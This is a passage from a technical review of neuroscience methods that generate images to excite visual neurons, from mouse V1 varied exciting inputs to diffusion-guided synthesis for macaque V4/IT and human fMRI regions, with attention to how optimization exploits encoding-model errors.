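Convergence of gradient ascent from every start shows that the model has one peak, but that peak could still be very elongated. By the quadratic approximation used earlier for tuning curves, if the curvature at the peak is a hundred times smaller in one direction than in another, the image can change ten times as much in that direction for the same drop in response.

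Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, looked for these slopes directly. For each neuron they synthesized 20 images that differ as much as possible while still exciting the neuron strongly. They call them varied exciting inputs, or VEIs; earlier work used the name diverse exciting inputs. The search begins with 20 noisy copies of the MEI and minimizes

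L = (1/n) Σᵢ max(c − rᵢ/r_MEI, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ).

Here n is 20, rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, and c is 0.85. The first term penalizes any image whose predicted response is below 85% of the response to the MEI, and it is zero once every image reaches that level. The second term rewards the smallest distance between any two images, where d measures the pixel difference within the area of the MEI. Each step therefore pushes apart the two images that are currently most alike. Rewarding the average distance instead could produce a few tight clusters far from one another. For each neuron, the researchers set the diversity weight λ to the largest value that kept the predicted responses to all 20 images above 85% of the response to the MEI.

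The researchers first tested the method on simulated cells with known answers. For simple cells, the 20 images were nearly identical Gabor patches. For complex cells, the stripes kept their orientation and spacing but shifted position, as expected. The researchers then scored the diversity of each real neuron's images on a scale from 0 (an ideal simple cell) to 1 (an ideal complex cell). The scores of the 10,228 V1 neurons from 14 mice covered this range without a clear gap.

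### Partial invariance and its test in the animal

In many neurons the variation was confined to part of the receptive field. One part of the image stayed the same across the VEIs, while the other looked like different cuttings from one sheet of patterned fabric. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance, and wrote it as a formula:

image = m_F · MEI + m_V · T.

The mask m_F keeps the fixed part of the most exciting input (MEI), and the mask m_V marks the rest, which the researchers filled with a random crop of a texture T optimized for the neuron. As an alternative, they filled the whole receptive field with texture crops, which would describe a cell that tolerates shifts everywhere in the field.

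They tested the synthesized images on the same neurons in two experiments. In the first, they showed ten VEIs for each of 149 neurons in two mice, repeating each image 20 times. Of the 1,490 images, 18.4% evoked a response significantly below 85% of the response to the MEI. But 20 noisy measurements can easily miss a shortfall, and the study's power analysis estimates that a typical VEI evoked between 64% and 73% of the MEI response. In the second experiment, with 500 neurons in eight mice, they showed each neuron's 20 VEIs once. The average response was 75% of the response to the MEI, compared with the predicted 85%.

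The model therefore overestimated how much the images could change without weakening the neurons' responses. To test whether the neurons are invariant at all, the researchers compared the VEIs with two sets of control images, all closer to the MEI in pixels than any VEI was. If only closeness to the MEI mattered, the controls should have excited the neurons more than the VEIs did.

| Images shown to the mice | Response relative to the VEIs |
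|---|---|
| MEI altered in random directions | 55% |
| Natural patches close to the MEI | 63% |
| Texture across the whole receptive field | 31% |
| Fixed part plus texture | 86% |

The controls excited the neurons clearly less than the VEIs did, so the VEIs do follow particular directions along which the response stays high. The weak responses to full textures are good evidence that these cells do not simply tolerate shifts everywhere. The researchers had mostly chosen neurons with highly diverse VEIs for this test, but a further experiment with randomly chosen, well-predicted neurons gave similar results.

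The researchers tested whether the 20 images might look the same to a mouse because of its poor eyesight. For each of 149 neurons, they picked two VEIs and trained a classifier to identify which one had been shown, using the activity of the whole recorded population. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% by chance, so activity in the visual cortex differs between the two images even though the target neuron responds to both.

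The two parts of the receptive field also contribute unequally. Blanking out the fixed part of the MEI lowered the response to 74%, and blanking out the variable part lowered it to 33%. Filling the fixed part with random natural patches lowered the response to 55% of that to the intact bipartite images. The wrong pattern there seems to be worse than no pattern, which suggests that it suppresses the cell as well as failing to excite it.

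The variable part tended to prefer finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues propose that the cells help detect object borders, where the texture is often finer on one side than on the other. To support this, they searched over a million crops of bird photographs with hand-marked outlines. For about half of 1,200 neurons, the boundary between the two parts matched the bird's outline better in the 100 most exciting crops than in random ones, while for 5% it matched worse. The encoding model ranked the crops, so the proposal about borders has less support than the bipartite structure, which the researchers tested in mice.

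A single MEI can also fail to show what suppresses a neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons that one kind of feature excites and another suppresses. It combined electrode recordings from V1 and two higher visual areas in mice with an encoding model, and found substantial populations of neurons that respond to a wide range of images instead of staying nearly silent for most. For such a neuron, the MEI shows only one end of the response range, and the least exciting image may be just as informative.

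Ding and colleagues' findings therefore qualify the 2019 conclusion. A neuron can have one best image, which gradient ascent finds reliably, and still respond strongly to images that differ from it systematically.

### Behavioural state

A neuron's MEI may also change with the animal's state. The 2019 model could not have captured this, because its modulator only multiplies each response by a gain. If the predicted response is g(b) · f(x), where b is the animal's behaviour and the gain g(b) is positive, then the same image x maximizes it for every b.

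Franke, Willeke and colleagues (2022), in *State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity*, removed this restriction by feeding pupil size and running speed into the network together with the image. The model could then learn a response f(x, b) in which the best image x depends on behaviour b. They also showed photographs in colour, using a projector with ultraviolet and green light sources because mice have cone cells sensitive to those wavelengths.

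For each neuron, the researchers computed one MEI for a quiet state, with a small pupil and no running, and another for an active state, with a large pupil and running. The spatial pattern hardly changed, but nearly all neurons preferred images with more green in the quiet state, and their preference moved toward ultraviolet in the active state. The shift appeared in all six mice. In four of them, it was already present in a model trained on active trials from only the first second after the change of state.

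In an inception loop, more than 65% of the 150 tested neurons responded most to their own colour MEIs, confirming that the MEIs worked. The researchers also checked the shift itself with a method that does not depend on the encoding model. They showed random patterns of spots and averaged the patterns that preceded each neuron's activity, separately for trials with small and large pupils. These averages also moved toward ultraviolet, though in the anterior part of V1 only when the researchers compared more extreme pupil sizes.

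Franke and colleagues conclude that pupil dilation alone causes the shift. Eye drops that widened the pupil were enough to produce it in a quiet animal, and experiments with drops that narrowed the pupil also supported the conclusion. A wider pupil lets in more light, which moves vision from the green-sensitive rods toward the cones. An MEI therefore reflects the whole path from the screen to the neuron, including the optics of the eye, so a change in it does not have to come from the cortex. The grayscale images of 2019 could not have shown this effect.

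### The area around the best image

V1 responses also depend on what surrounds the MEI, although the inception loop treats only the MEI's area as relevant. Classical experiments with gratings found that a surround with the same orientation as the centre suppresses the response more than a perpendicular one.

Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistics of natural scenes shape contextual modulation in the visual cortex*, kept each neuron's best centre image fixed and optimized only the surround. They synthesized one surround to raise the model's predicted response to the centre and another to lower it, and recordings in mice confirmed both effects. The surrounds that raised the response looked like natural continuations of the centre, while those that lowered it broke the centre's pattern. The group found similar principles in macaque V1.

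This seems to contradict the classical result, since a surrounding grating with the same orientation also continues the pattern in the centre. But the mouse and macaque models also predicted responses to gratings accurately, so the same kind of model can account for both results. Gratings are a narrow set of images, and a rule that holds for them may not hold for natural patterns.

In their 2023 preprint, *Pattern completion and disruption characterize contextual modulation in mouse visual cortex*, Fu and colleagues argued that theories in which the cortex removes predictable information cannot explain the results. Under such theories, a neuron should respond less when the surround predicts the centre. In the journal version, they propose a Bayesian account, in which a neuron's activity reflects how probable its preferred feature is, given both the centre and the surround. Contours and textures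 tend to continue in natural scenes, so a matching surround makes the feature in the centre more probable.

An MEI that fades to grey at its edges therefore shows what the neuron prefers when the surround is empty. The grey may partly result from the contrast limit. If the total contrast of the image is fixed, adding contrast to the surround leaves less for the centre, where it probably raises the response more.

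### A foundation model of mouse visual cortex

Each inception loop so far needed a new model for every mouse, and enough recording time to train it. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Eric Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) reduced this requirement by pooling data from several animals. A foundation model is a network that learns from a large, varied dataset and can then be adapted to a new task with little further training.

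The researchers trained one shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. The core processes video instead of still images and includes recurrent parts that carry information from one moment to the next. For a new mouse, they froze the core and fitted only the parts specific to that animal: its viewpoint, its behaviour and the readout of each neuron.

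They compared these models with ones they trained from scratch on the new mouse. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise. On new natural videos, models with the shared core reached a median accuracy of 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of recordings per mouse, while models trained from scratch needed over an hour.

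The advantage also held for kinds of images absent from all the training data, including moving Gabor patches, flashing dots and patterned noise. For moving Gabor patches, the shared core needed 16 minutes of natural video to reach an accuracy of 0.55, while the models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. This matters for an inception loop because MEIs are also unlike the photographs or videos that train the model. But these tests measure accuracy on images the experimenter chose in advance. A search can still find an image whose response the model overestimates, so accuracy on dots and Gabor patches does not guarantee that an MEI will excite the real neuron as predicted.

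Ding and colleagues tested that step in three more mice. They adapted the foundation model to each mouse with video data and used it to predict responses to still photographs. They then trained a smaller network on these predictions and used it to synthesize MEIs and VEIs. After fitting the foundation model, they used no recorded responses to still photographs from that mouse to produce the images. Across 399 neurons, the VEIs evoked 80% of the response to the MEIs, close to the predicted 85%.

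The two ways of building a model gave less consistent estimates of how invariant each neuron is. The correlation between diversity scores from this smaller network and those from a network trained directly on responses to photographs was 0.46, so one score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. For a separate index of bipartite invariance, the correlation was 0.66.

The indirect route made it possible to study a mouse after its death. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded from more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then sliced its brain for electron microscopy to map the connections. Wang and colleagues had 14 recording sessions from that mouse, with an average of 42 minutes of training data each. Using the shared core raised the median accuracy from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76.

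With this model, Ding and colleagues asked whether neurons build invariance from less invariant inputs, as Hubel and Wiesel had suggested for complex cells. They examined 706 connected pairs involving 19 sending neurons. The diversity score rose by an average of 0.16 from the sending to the receiving neuron, compared with 0.14 in control pairs, whose branches ran close together without forming a synapse (P = 0.04). The difference fits the proposal but is small, and the receiving neurons were no more invariant on average than the neurons in the control pairs. The diversity scores also depend on synthesized images that researchers can no longer show to that mouse.

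## Model error and diffusion priors in macaque V4 and IT

Walker and colleagues confirmed in living mice that images optimized through a model of V1 excite the real neurons more than several kinds of control image. Neurons in macaque V4 and IT respond to more complicated features and are harder to model, so an optimized image is more likely to score highly because of a mistake in the model. Researchers have tried to limit this by testing images in the animal, using a diffusion model to keep the images natural, and checking them on a second model.

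### Why optimization selects errors

Suppose that a model's prediction m for an image is the neuron's true average response t plus an error e:

m = t + e.

Measure all three as distances from their averages, in standard deviations of the true response. Suppose also that t and e are independent, follow bell curves and have equal variance. Among images with a given prediction, the average true response is then

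E[t | m] = m · var(t) / [var(t) + var(e)] = m/2.

An image predicted to reach 4 is therefore expected to reach only 2. The model's average error is zero overall, but picking images with high predictions favours those with large positive errors.

In the direct loop, an experimenter can average out spike counts that were high by chance by showing the image again. Repetition does not reduce a model's error, because the model makes the same wrong prediction each time.

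The example assumes that the error is independent of the true response. A well-fitted regression can avoid the overestimate for images like those it was trained on, because fitting pulls uncertain predictions toward the average. This correction does not carry over to unfamiliar images, where the errors may also be larger. If the error's standard deviation were twice that of the true response, an image with a predicted response of 4 would have a true response of only 0.8 on average.

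Gradient ascent can do worse still, because it changes the image in whatever way raises the prediction fastest. For example, a neuron's response might rise by 1 for each unit of feature A and not depend on feature B, such as a fine pixel pattern. The model has the right slope for A but a mistaken slope of 3 for B. Natural images vary in A with a standard deviation of 1, and independently in B with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so across these images the model's predictions still share 92% of their variance with the true responses. But gradient ascent adds three units of B for every unit of A, which raises the true response by 1 and the prediction by 10. The other 90% of the predicted gain does not occur.

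Testing the model on new photographs would not reveal the mistake, because photographs vary so little in B.

### Driving V4 sites beyond their natural range

In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (*Science*, 2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo ran a model-guided loop in macaque V4. For each recording site, they fitted which part of the image affects it and how much each feature from a middle layer of AlexNet contributes. On naturalistic images held out from fitting, the models accounted for nearly 90% of the variance that the image could explain.

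They then synthesized images by gradient ascent on the pixels, with two goals. The first was to push one site's firing above its natural range, meaning above the highest response to several hundred naturalistic images. The second was to excite one site while keeping the others quiet. For that goal, they maximized the target's share of the predicted activity:

S = exp(r_target) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ),

where rⱼ is the predicted response of site j, and the sum covers the target and all the other sites. S approaches 1 when the target's predicted response is far above all the rest.

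The researchers showed the images to the monkeys and recorded from the same sites. They met the first goal at most sites, and the typical response was roughly 40% above the natural maximum. They only partly met the second goal. The synthesized images isolated most target sites better than the best naturalistic image did, even when the target site's receptive field overlapped those of other sites, but they often failed to silence the other sites.

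The second goal, exciting one site while keeping the others quiet, is probably harder for the model as well as for the neurons. Any search for images that excite a site favors those for which the model overestimates that site's response, and the second goal also favors images for which it underestimates the other sites' responses. The sites may also share so many inputs that no image can separate them completely, and it is impossible to tell from a low score alone whether model error or shared input is the cause.

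The recordings also showed how well the models predicted responses to unfamiliar images. The models accounted for only a little over half of the explainable variance in responses to the synthesized images, far less than for the naturalistic ones, but they were still accurate enough to find images that drove the sites beyond their natural range. As with the evolved images, though, a larger collection of natural images would have raised the top of that range.

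### Comparing the two loops at the same IT sites

Ponce and colleagues compared the direct and model-guided loops at two sites in the posterior IT of monkey Ri, one of which was the neuron Ri-10. In four experiments, they evolved images with XDream while also recording responses to natural images. They used the responses to natural images to fit a linear model on AlexNet's fc6 features, separately for each site and experiment. They then optimized images through these models in three ways:

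- by changing the pixels directly;
- by changing the pixels while shifting the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that survive small shifts build up;
- by changing the codes of the generator that XDream uses.

In a fifth experiment, the monkey saw 1,418 images, each 25 to 36 times. These were the evolved images, the model-optimized images, and the best and worst natural images. The evolved images excited the sites significantly more than the model-optimized images, whether the optimization had changed pixels or generator codes. Shifting the image during optimization improved the pixel-based images, but the model still overestimated responses to the model-optimized images.

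The most informative comparison is between the two searches over generator codes. Both used the same generator, so the generator prior alone cannot explain why the evolved images did better. The most likely explanation is that the evolved images came from a search that used the neuron's responses, while the other search used a model's predictions, although the two also used different optimizers. The result shows that a generator prior does not make an inaccurate model safe to optimize.

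The model also erred in the opposite direction, underestimating responses to the evolved images even though it predicted responses to natural images reasonably well. Ponce and colleagues found the same in a separate test with about 2,500 natural images and 244 evolved ones, each shown at least ten times. They found it again with another neuron and other network layers. They conclude that the evolved images contain features to which the model did not generalize.

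Selection could explain part of this underestimate. The evolution picked images for their true responses, which favours images that the neuron responds to more than the model predicts. If a well-calibrated model explains half the variance in a neuron's responses, then for an image whose true response is 4 standard deviations above the mean, the model will on average predict a response only 2 standard deviations above it. We would therefore expect some underestimation even if the evolved images contained no unfamiliar features.

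This comparison covers only two sites in one animal. The model was also simple, and a better one might have changed the outcome. Ponce and colleagues note that other groups had used the model-guided approach successfully in V1 and V4.

They call the fitted network a "substitute model", a term also used in research on fooling image classifiers. An attacker who cannot see a classifier's weights can train a substitute that imitates the classifier, compute gradients on the substitute, and hope that the resulting image also fools the original. Alternatively, the attacker can send images to the original and use its outputs to improve them. XDream resembles the second approach because Xiao and Kreiman designed it for targets that provide only a few, possibly noisy, activation values.

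The direct loop avoids model error but needs a new series of noisy presentations for each target. A single encoding model covers many neurons and can be reused for new goals, such as exciting one site while suppressing its neighbours. The direct loop is therefore most useful when models are poor and the experimenter cares about only a few sites. An experimenter could also combine the two by recording responses to the model's best images, refitting the model and searching again. The new data would cover the images where the search had exploited the model's errors.

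### Energy-guided diffusion

In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023), Pierzchlewicz and colleagues worked with encoding models of macaque V4. They argued that as these models become deeper, ordinary gradient ascent fits images to the quirks of the particular model, and they addressed this problem by changing the image prior.

Their method, EGG, uses a diffusion model that has already learned to generate natural images. An energy function gives each image x a number that is low when the image has the desired property. To excite a neuron with predicted response f(x), the energy is

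E(x) = −f(x).

The method then aims to draw images from a distribution proportional to

p(x) · exp[−λE(x)] = p(x) · exp[λf(x)],

where p(x) is the diffusion model's probability for the image and λ sets the strength of the guidance. At each denoising step, the image moves in the direction

∇ log p(x) + λ∇f(x).

The first term makes the image more like a natural image, and the second raises the predicted response. Because the two terms are separate, the same diffusion model works with any encoding model without further training.

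The earlier example with features A and B shows why this can help. Natural images vary little in B, so adding much of it makes an image very improbable. If natural variation in both features follows a bell curve, the guided images contain on average 0.03 units of B for each unit of A, and the false share of the predicted gain falls from 90% to about 8%.

The prior cannot remove errors in features that vary among natural images. For example, if the model overestimates a neuron's response to fur, the diffusion model can easily draw fur. The prior can also hide a real preference, because the guided images would contain very little of feature B even if it did excite the neuron. This is a practical concern because images evolved from macaque neurons' responses through DeePSim excited many sites strongly without looking natural.

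Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tested whether images made using one encoding model also strongly activated a model built differently. One of their models used a ResNet trained to classify photographs. The other learned its features from the neural recordings and used an attention mechanism to predict each neuron's response from those features. EGG images and ordinary gradient-ascent images produced similar activations in the type of model used to make them, but EGG images produced higher activations in the other type. EGG also needed 4.7 times less computing time.

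The researchers also changed the guidance to generate more natural-looking images, with predicted responses similar to those for highly activating photographs. They reconstructed images using a different energy function, which compares the predicted activity of many neurons with a target pattern. These reconstructions also transferred better between models than those made by gradient ascent.

All these scores came from encoding models, and the paper does not report showing the images to animals. The comparison is still good evidence that gradient ascent exploited features specific to one model.

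### Visualizing groups of IT neurons

A guided diffusion model can also show what a pattern of activity across many neurons represents. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called MIG-Vis. The team applied it to existing recordings of IT neurons in two macaques that had viewed grayscale images of objects from eight categories. Single neurons in these recordings carried information about both an object's category and its rotation.

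MIG-Vis first compresses the population's activity into a shorter list of numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The numbers are divided into several groups, and training penalizes statistical dependence between them. The researchers also trained some of the groups to predict each object's category and rotation angles, because such groups rarely emerge reliably without labels.

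To find out what a group represents, the method starts from a photograph and the numbers z that describe the neural response to it. It shifts every number in the chosen group by the same amount γ, which can be positive or negative:

z̃ = z + γ.

It then looks for a version of the photograph that fits the shifted numbers. To do this, the guidance increases the mutual information between the image and the numbers, a measure of how much you can learn about one from the other. A separate network estimates this measure after learning to pick an image's own numbers from a batch that includes those of other images. Maximizing the numbers themselves would make little sense, because a large negative value may be as meaningful as a large positive one.

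At denoising step t, the current image yₜ is still noisy, so the method estimates the finished image as

ŷ₀ = (yₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε) / √αₜ.

Here ε is the noise that the diffusion model predicts, and αₜ is the share of the original image's variance left at that step. The guidance network evaluates this estimate. The process starts from a partly noised version of the photograph, which preserves its layout and contours. This makes it easier to attribute differences between the original and final images to the shift in z.

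Wang and colleagues report that changing different groups altered an object's pose, its category, or details within a category. The labels partly determined this outcome, because the network had to place information about pose and category in particular groups. The usefulness of the labels shows that the recorded activity contained this information, but not that IT itself divides it into these groups.

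The edited images are also predictions, because nobody recorded the neurons' responses to them, only to the original photographs. If the guidance network had learned to associate a group with some incidental feature of the eight categories, the edited images would show that feature just as clearly. An experimenter could test the interpretation by showing the edited images to a monkey and checking whether the population's activity shifts by γ in the chosen group and stays the same in the others.

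### Turning selectivity into text

A written description carries far less detail than a set of pixels, so using one is another way to restrict the images a search can produce. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a short description of a neuron's selectivity is enough to generate images that excite it. The study used encoding models, which it calls digital twins, for 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4.

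For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the encoding model and kept the 15 with the highest and the 15 with the lowest predicted responses. Google's language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each image, then summarized each set of captions as a hypothesis about what excites or suppresses the neuron. Gemini turned each hypothesis into prompts, which the image generator Imagen 4.0 used to draw new pictures. The researchers adjusted the position, size and orientation of these pictures to suit the neuron's receptive field, then used the encoding model to predict the neuron's responses to them.

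To check how much the captions preserved, they also generated new images from the captions alone and compared them with the originals, using features from a vision network. Matched pairs were much more similar than random pairs. The new images tended to keep the object category, colour and rough layout, while fine detail varied.

The table gives the share of neurons for which the generated images passed each threshold, measured against the model's predictions for natural images.

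| Test | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exciting images, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | over 96% |
| Suppressing images, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 56% |

Random photographs passed the upper threshold for about 10% of neurons. The descriptions therefore contain useful information about selectivity in the model, particularly in V4, where they often combine shape, colour and texture. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression in V1 may depend on features too simple or too fine to put into words. The V1 images were also grayscale while the V4 images were in colour, so differences between the two areas may not be due to their neurons alone.

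The upper threshold is fairly low for a claim about what a neuron prefers. By definition, 5% of the 1.2 million natural images, or 60,000, exceed the 95th percentile. An image could pass the test and still evoke a far weaker response than the 15 photographs behind the description. The test shows that the description leads to an image that evokes a strong response in the model, but not that it describes the image that evokes the strongest response.

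The written step makes it hard for the search to exploit invisible pixel patterns, because Gemini is unlikely to describe them and Imagen is unlikely to draw them. It does not protect against broader errors in the encoding model, because the same model selected the photographs and scored the final images. If the model wrongly predicts that a V4 neuron responds to orange stripes, striped photographs will enter the top 15, Gemini will describe orange stripes, Imagen will draw them, and the model will give the images a high score.

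Lad and colleagues describe their closed loop as a move toward causal validation. The loop tests whether the description captures what drives the model, because Imagen generates new images that were not used to write the description, but it does not test the model itself.

### What a second model can confirm

Scoring the images on a separate model would be a stricter test than using the same one twice. How much stricter depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Return to the first example, in which a prediction of 4 from one model corresponds to an average true response of 2. Suppose that the second model is equally accurate and that the errors of the two models have a correlation of ρ. For the same image, the second model's prediction averages

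E[m₂ | m₁ = 4] = 2 + 2ρ.

The true response averages 2 in every case. The second model predicts 2 if its errors are unrelated to the first model's, 3 if they correlate at 0.5, and 4 if they are identical. It therefore removes only the part of the first model's error that the two models don't share.

Two models of the same neurons are likely to share errors. They usually learn from the same recordings, so both may fit the same noise, and neither learns from kinds of images the animal never saw. Their features may also come from networks with similar architectures or training photographs. Adversarial examples made for one image classifier often fool others, which shows that separately trained networks can make the same mistake.

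A large drop in the second model's prediction is therefore more informative than agreement, which can't rule out errors that the two models share. A drop suggests that the first model's score depended on something specific to that model, as with the gradient-ascent images in the V4 study, but the second model could also be the one that is wrong.

Diffusion keeps EGG's images close to natural photographs, and the predictions of models trained on photographs may agree more for such images than for those made by gradient ascent. This is probably a real benefit, because the predictions are also likely to be more accurate for images close to photographs. But some of the agreement could come from shared errors about natural features, and the cross-model test cannot measure how much.

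Researchers can make the second model more independent by fitting it to recordings of the same neurons responding to different images, and by using a network with a different architecture and training set. They also have to leave it out of the image search. Optimizing an image on the average of both models increases the true response if their errors differ. With unrelated errors and an average prediction of 4, the true response rises from 2 to about 2.7. But researchers can then no longer use either model as an independent test of the image.

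The most practical use of a second model may be to choose which images to show the animal during recordings. A computer can screen thousands of candidates and discard those that excite only one model, leaving a much smaller set to test.

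## Guiding diffusion models toward human brain regions

In *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration*, Luo, Wehbe and colleagues (2023) used guided diffusion to generate images that should excite a chosen region of interest (ROI) in the human brain. An ROI is a set of fMRI voxels treated as a unit. Their method, BrainDiVE, has the same general form as the energy-guided diffusion for macaque V4, but it generates complex colour scenes and targets regions that respond to faces, places, bodies, words or food.

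### The fMRI data and the encoding model

The recordings come from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), in which eight people viewed thousands of photographs of everyday scenes in a high-field scanner. The main analyses use data from the four people who saw 10,000 photographs three times each. Luo and colleagues expressed each voxel's response in standard deviations from its session average, then averaged the responses across the three viewings of each photograph. They fit the model on the about 9,000 photographs unique to each person and tested it on the other 1,000 or so, which all eight people shared.

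The model starts with CLIP, a pair of networks that learn from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Luo and colleagues left CLIP's image network unchanged and used it to turn each photograph I into a vector c(I) of 512 numbers, scaled to length one. They then fitted a linear equation for each voxel i in higher visual cortex, separately for each person:

Mᵢ(I) = wᵢ · c(I) + bᵢ.

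Mᵢ(I) is the predicted response, wᵢ holds the voxel's 512 weights, and bᵢ is a constant. To predict the response of a region, they average over its n voxels:

f(I) = (1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢ(I) = w̄ · c(I) + b̄,

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the weights and constants. Because c(I) has a fixed length, f is highest when c(I) points in the direction of w̄.

Luo and colleagues note that the fitted weights play the role of a text prompt. BrainDiVE pulls an image toward w̄ just as ordinary CLIP guidance pulls it toward a caption's vector, although w̄ probably can't be translated efficiently into words.

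### One denoising step

BrainDiVE generates images with Stable Diffusion, which denoises a compressed version of each image in 50 steps. A decoder then turns the result into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The text prompt is left empty, so only the encoding model guides what the image shows.

The encoding model learned from clean photographs, so BrainDiVE, like MIG-Vis, first estimates the finished image from the noisy one:

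x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ.

Here xₜ is the noisy compressed image at step t, ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of its noise, and αₜ rises from near 0 to near 1 as denoising proceeds. BrainDiVE then mixes x̂₀ with the current image:

x′ₜ = √(1 − αₜ) · x̂₀ + [1 − √(1 − αₜ)] · xₜ.

Early on, the mixture consists almost entirely of the estimate. Near the end it is mostly xₜ, which by then contains little noise.

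The decoder turns x′ₜ into a picture, and the encoding model predicts the region's mean response to it. BrainDiVE computes the gradient of this prediction with respect to xₜ and uses it to change the noise estimate:

ε′ = ε̂ − γ√(1 − αₜ) · ∇f(D(x′ₜ)).

The scale γ is 130. The formula has a minus sign because the denoising step removes ε′ from the image. Subtracting the gradient from the noise therefore adds it to the image, which raises the predicted response.

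The gradient and the diffusion model sometimes conflict. In one run for body-selective voxels, the diffusion model had already formed three natural bodies when the gradient added an extra arm. In a run for word-selective voxels, the gradient pushed the image toward horizontal lines of text, but the diffusion model warped them.

### How the prior shapes the images

If guidance worked perfectly, BrainDiVE would draw images from the same kind of distribution as the energy-guided method for V4, proportional to

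p(x) · exp[g f(x)],

with g as the strength of the guidance. Suppose the unguided generator draws type A 90% of the time and type B 10% of the time, and that the predicted responses are 1 and 2. The share of type B after guidance is

0.1e^(2g) / (0.9e^g + 0.1e^(2g)).

Type B makes up about 23% of the images at g = 1 and 69% at g = 3. With weak guidance, most images show the type that excites the region less, because that type is more common in the generator's prior. If type B were only 0.1% of the prior, it would make up 2% of the images at g = 3.

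Stronger guidance does not remove every effect of the prior. If both types evoked the same predicted response, 90% of the images would show type A at any value of g. A viewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the region prefers A.

Real guidance only approximates this formula, because it evaluates each noisy image using a single estimate of the finished picture, although many are possible, and it takes a limited number of steps. The value of γ also shows that the formula doesn't hold exactly. If it did, γ would play the role of g, and an image with a predicted response just 0.1 standard deviations higher would be weighted e^13, or about 440,000, times more heavily. Nearly every sample would then have a predicted response close to the highest available. In practice, Luo and colleagues generated hundreds of images per region and used the encoding model to pick the best.

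### Images for face, place, body, word and food regions

Luo and colleagues first targeted large groups of voxels that earlier experiments had identified as selective for one of the five categories. They generated 1,000 images for each group and ranked them by predicted response. They used a second, larger CLIP-type network to classify the images into the five categories. For comparison, they also classified the NSD photographs that had evoked the strongest measured responses in the same voxels. The table gives the share of images that the network assigned to the expected category.

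| Target voxels | Person 1, top 100 photographs | Person 1, top 100 generated | Person 2, top 100 photographs | Person 2, top 100 generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 40% | 61% | 45% | 68% |
| Places | 68% | 97% | 79% | 100% |
| Bodies | 49% | 75% | 60% | 69% |
| Words | 30% | 60% | 49% | 62% |
| Food | 78% | 92% | 85% | 95% |

Across all eight people, the generated images had the higher share in 38 of the 40 comparisons. In the two exceptions, words in one person and bodies in another, their share was one percentage point lower.

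These scores measure how clearly an image belongs to a category, not how strongly it excites the region. An everyday photograph may show a face, a body and a plate of food together, but the classifier assigns it only one category. The researchers also selected the two sets differently, ranking the photographs by noisy fMRI measurements and the generated images by noise-free predictions. Ranking the photographs by predicted response too would remove this difference. Ranking 1,000 unguided images from Stable Diffusion would show how much of the result comes from guidance and how much from picking the best tenth.

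The original study did not measure brain responses to the generated images. It evaluated them using model predictions, classifier labels and human judgements. Luo and colleagues called for new fMRI recordings to test whether the images activate their target regions, and Henderson, Luo and colleagues (2025) later reported such a test in *Generative modeling tools for characterizing human higher visual cortex*.

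### Regions that share a category, and proposed subdivisions

BrainDiVE may be more useful for comparing regions that respond to the same category. After initial tests showed little difference between regions within the place, word and body networks, Luo and colleagues compared the occipital face area (OFA) with the fusiform face area (FFA). Earlier work suggests that the FFA represents faces more abstractly than the OFA.

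Luo and colleagues also looked for subdivisions within two regions by grouping voxels whose weight vectors wᵢ pointed in similar directions. The food region split into two clusters, one nearer the brain's midline. The occipital place area (OPA) split into a front and a back part in all four people. They then generated 500 images for each cluster.

Online participants compared groups of images from the two regions or clusters and chose which group had more of some property, or answered "same". The table gives averages across the four people scanned. Each pair of numbers shows the share of answers for FFA or the first cluster, followed by the share for OFA or the second cluster.

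| Question | NSD photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| More photorealistic faces (FFA, OFA) | 41%, 22% | 70%, 13% |
| More animals (FFA, OFA) | 25%, 53% | 18%, 59% |
| More abstract shapes or lines (FFA, OFA) | 16%, 30% | 14%, 60% |
| More vegetables or fruit (food clusters) | 25%, 57% | 10%, 72% |
| More colourful (food clusters) | 19%, 47% | 11%, 72% |
| More indoor scenes (OPA clusters) | 80%, 10% | 89%, 7% |
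| Farther away (OPA clusters) | 6%, 82% | 4%, 92% |

The photographs show the same differences, so they are not artifacts of the diffusion model. The differences are larger in the generated images, which helps researchers form a hypothesis but overstates how much the regions differ when people look at ordinary scenes. Only ten participants answered each question, and their answers varied considerably.

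The participants confirmed that the pictures differ, and the photographs link those differences to measured responses, but neither result shows that a region has two separate parts. A clustering algorithm can also split a smooth gradient in two, for example if preference for distant scenes changed gradually along OPA. The clusters come from CLIP weights, so the method can separate voxels only by differences that CLIP represents.

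NeuroGen, an earlier method, uses an fMRI encoding model to search BigGAN for images. Its images for FFA contained more animal faces than BrainDiVE's, which mostly showed human faces, as did the photographs that excited FFA most. The generator's prior probably contributed to this difference, because BigGAN is restricted to ImageNet classes, which include many animals but no class for human faces. The two methods also used different encoding models, so the comparison does not isolate the generator's effect.

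### When the encoder, generator and classifier learned from similar data

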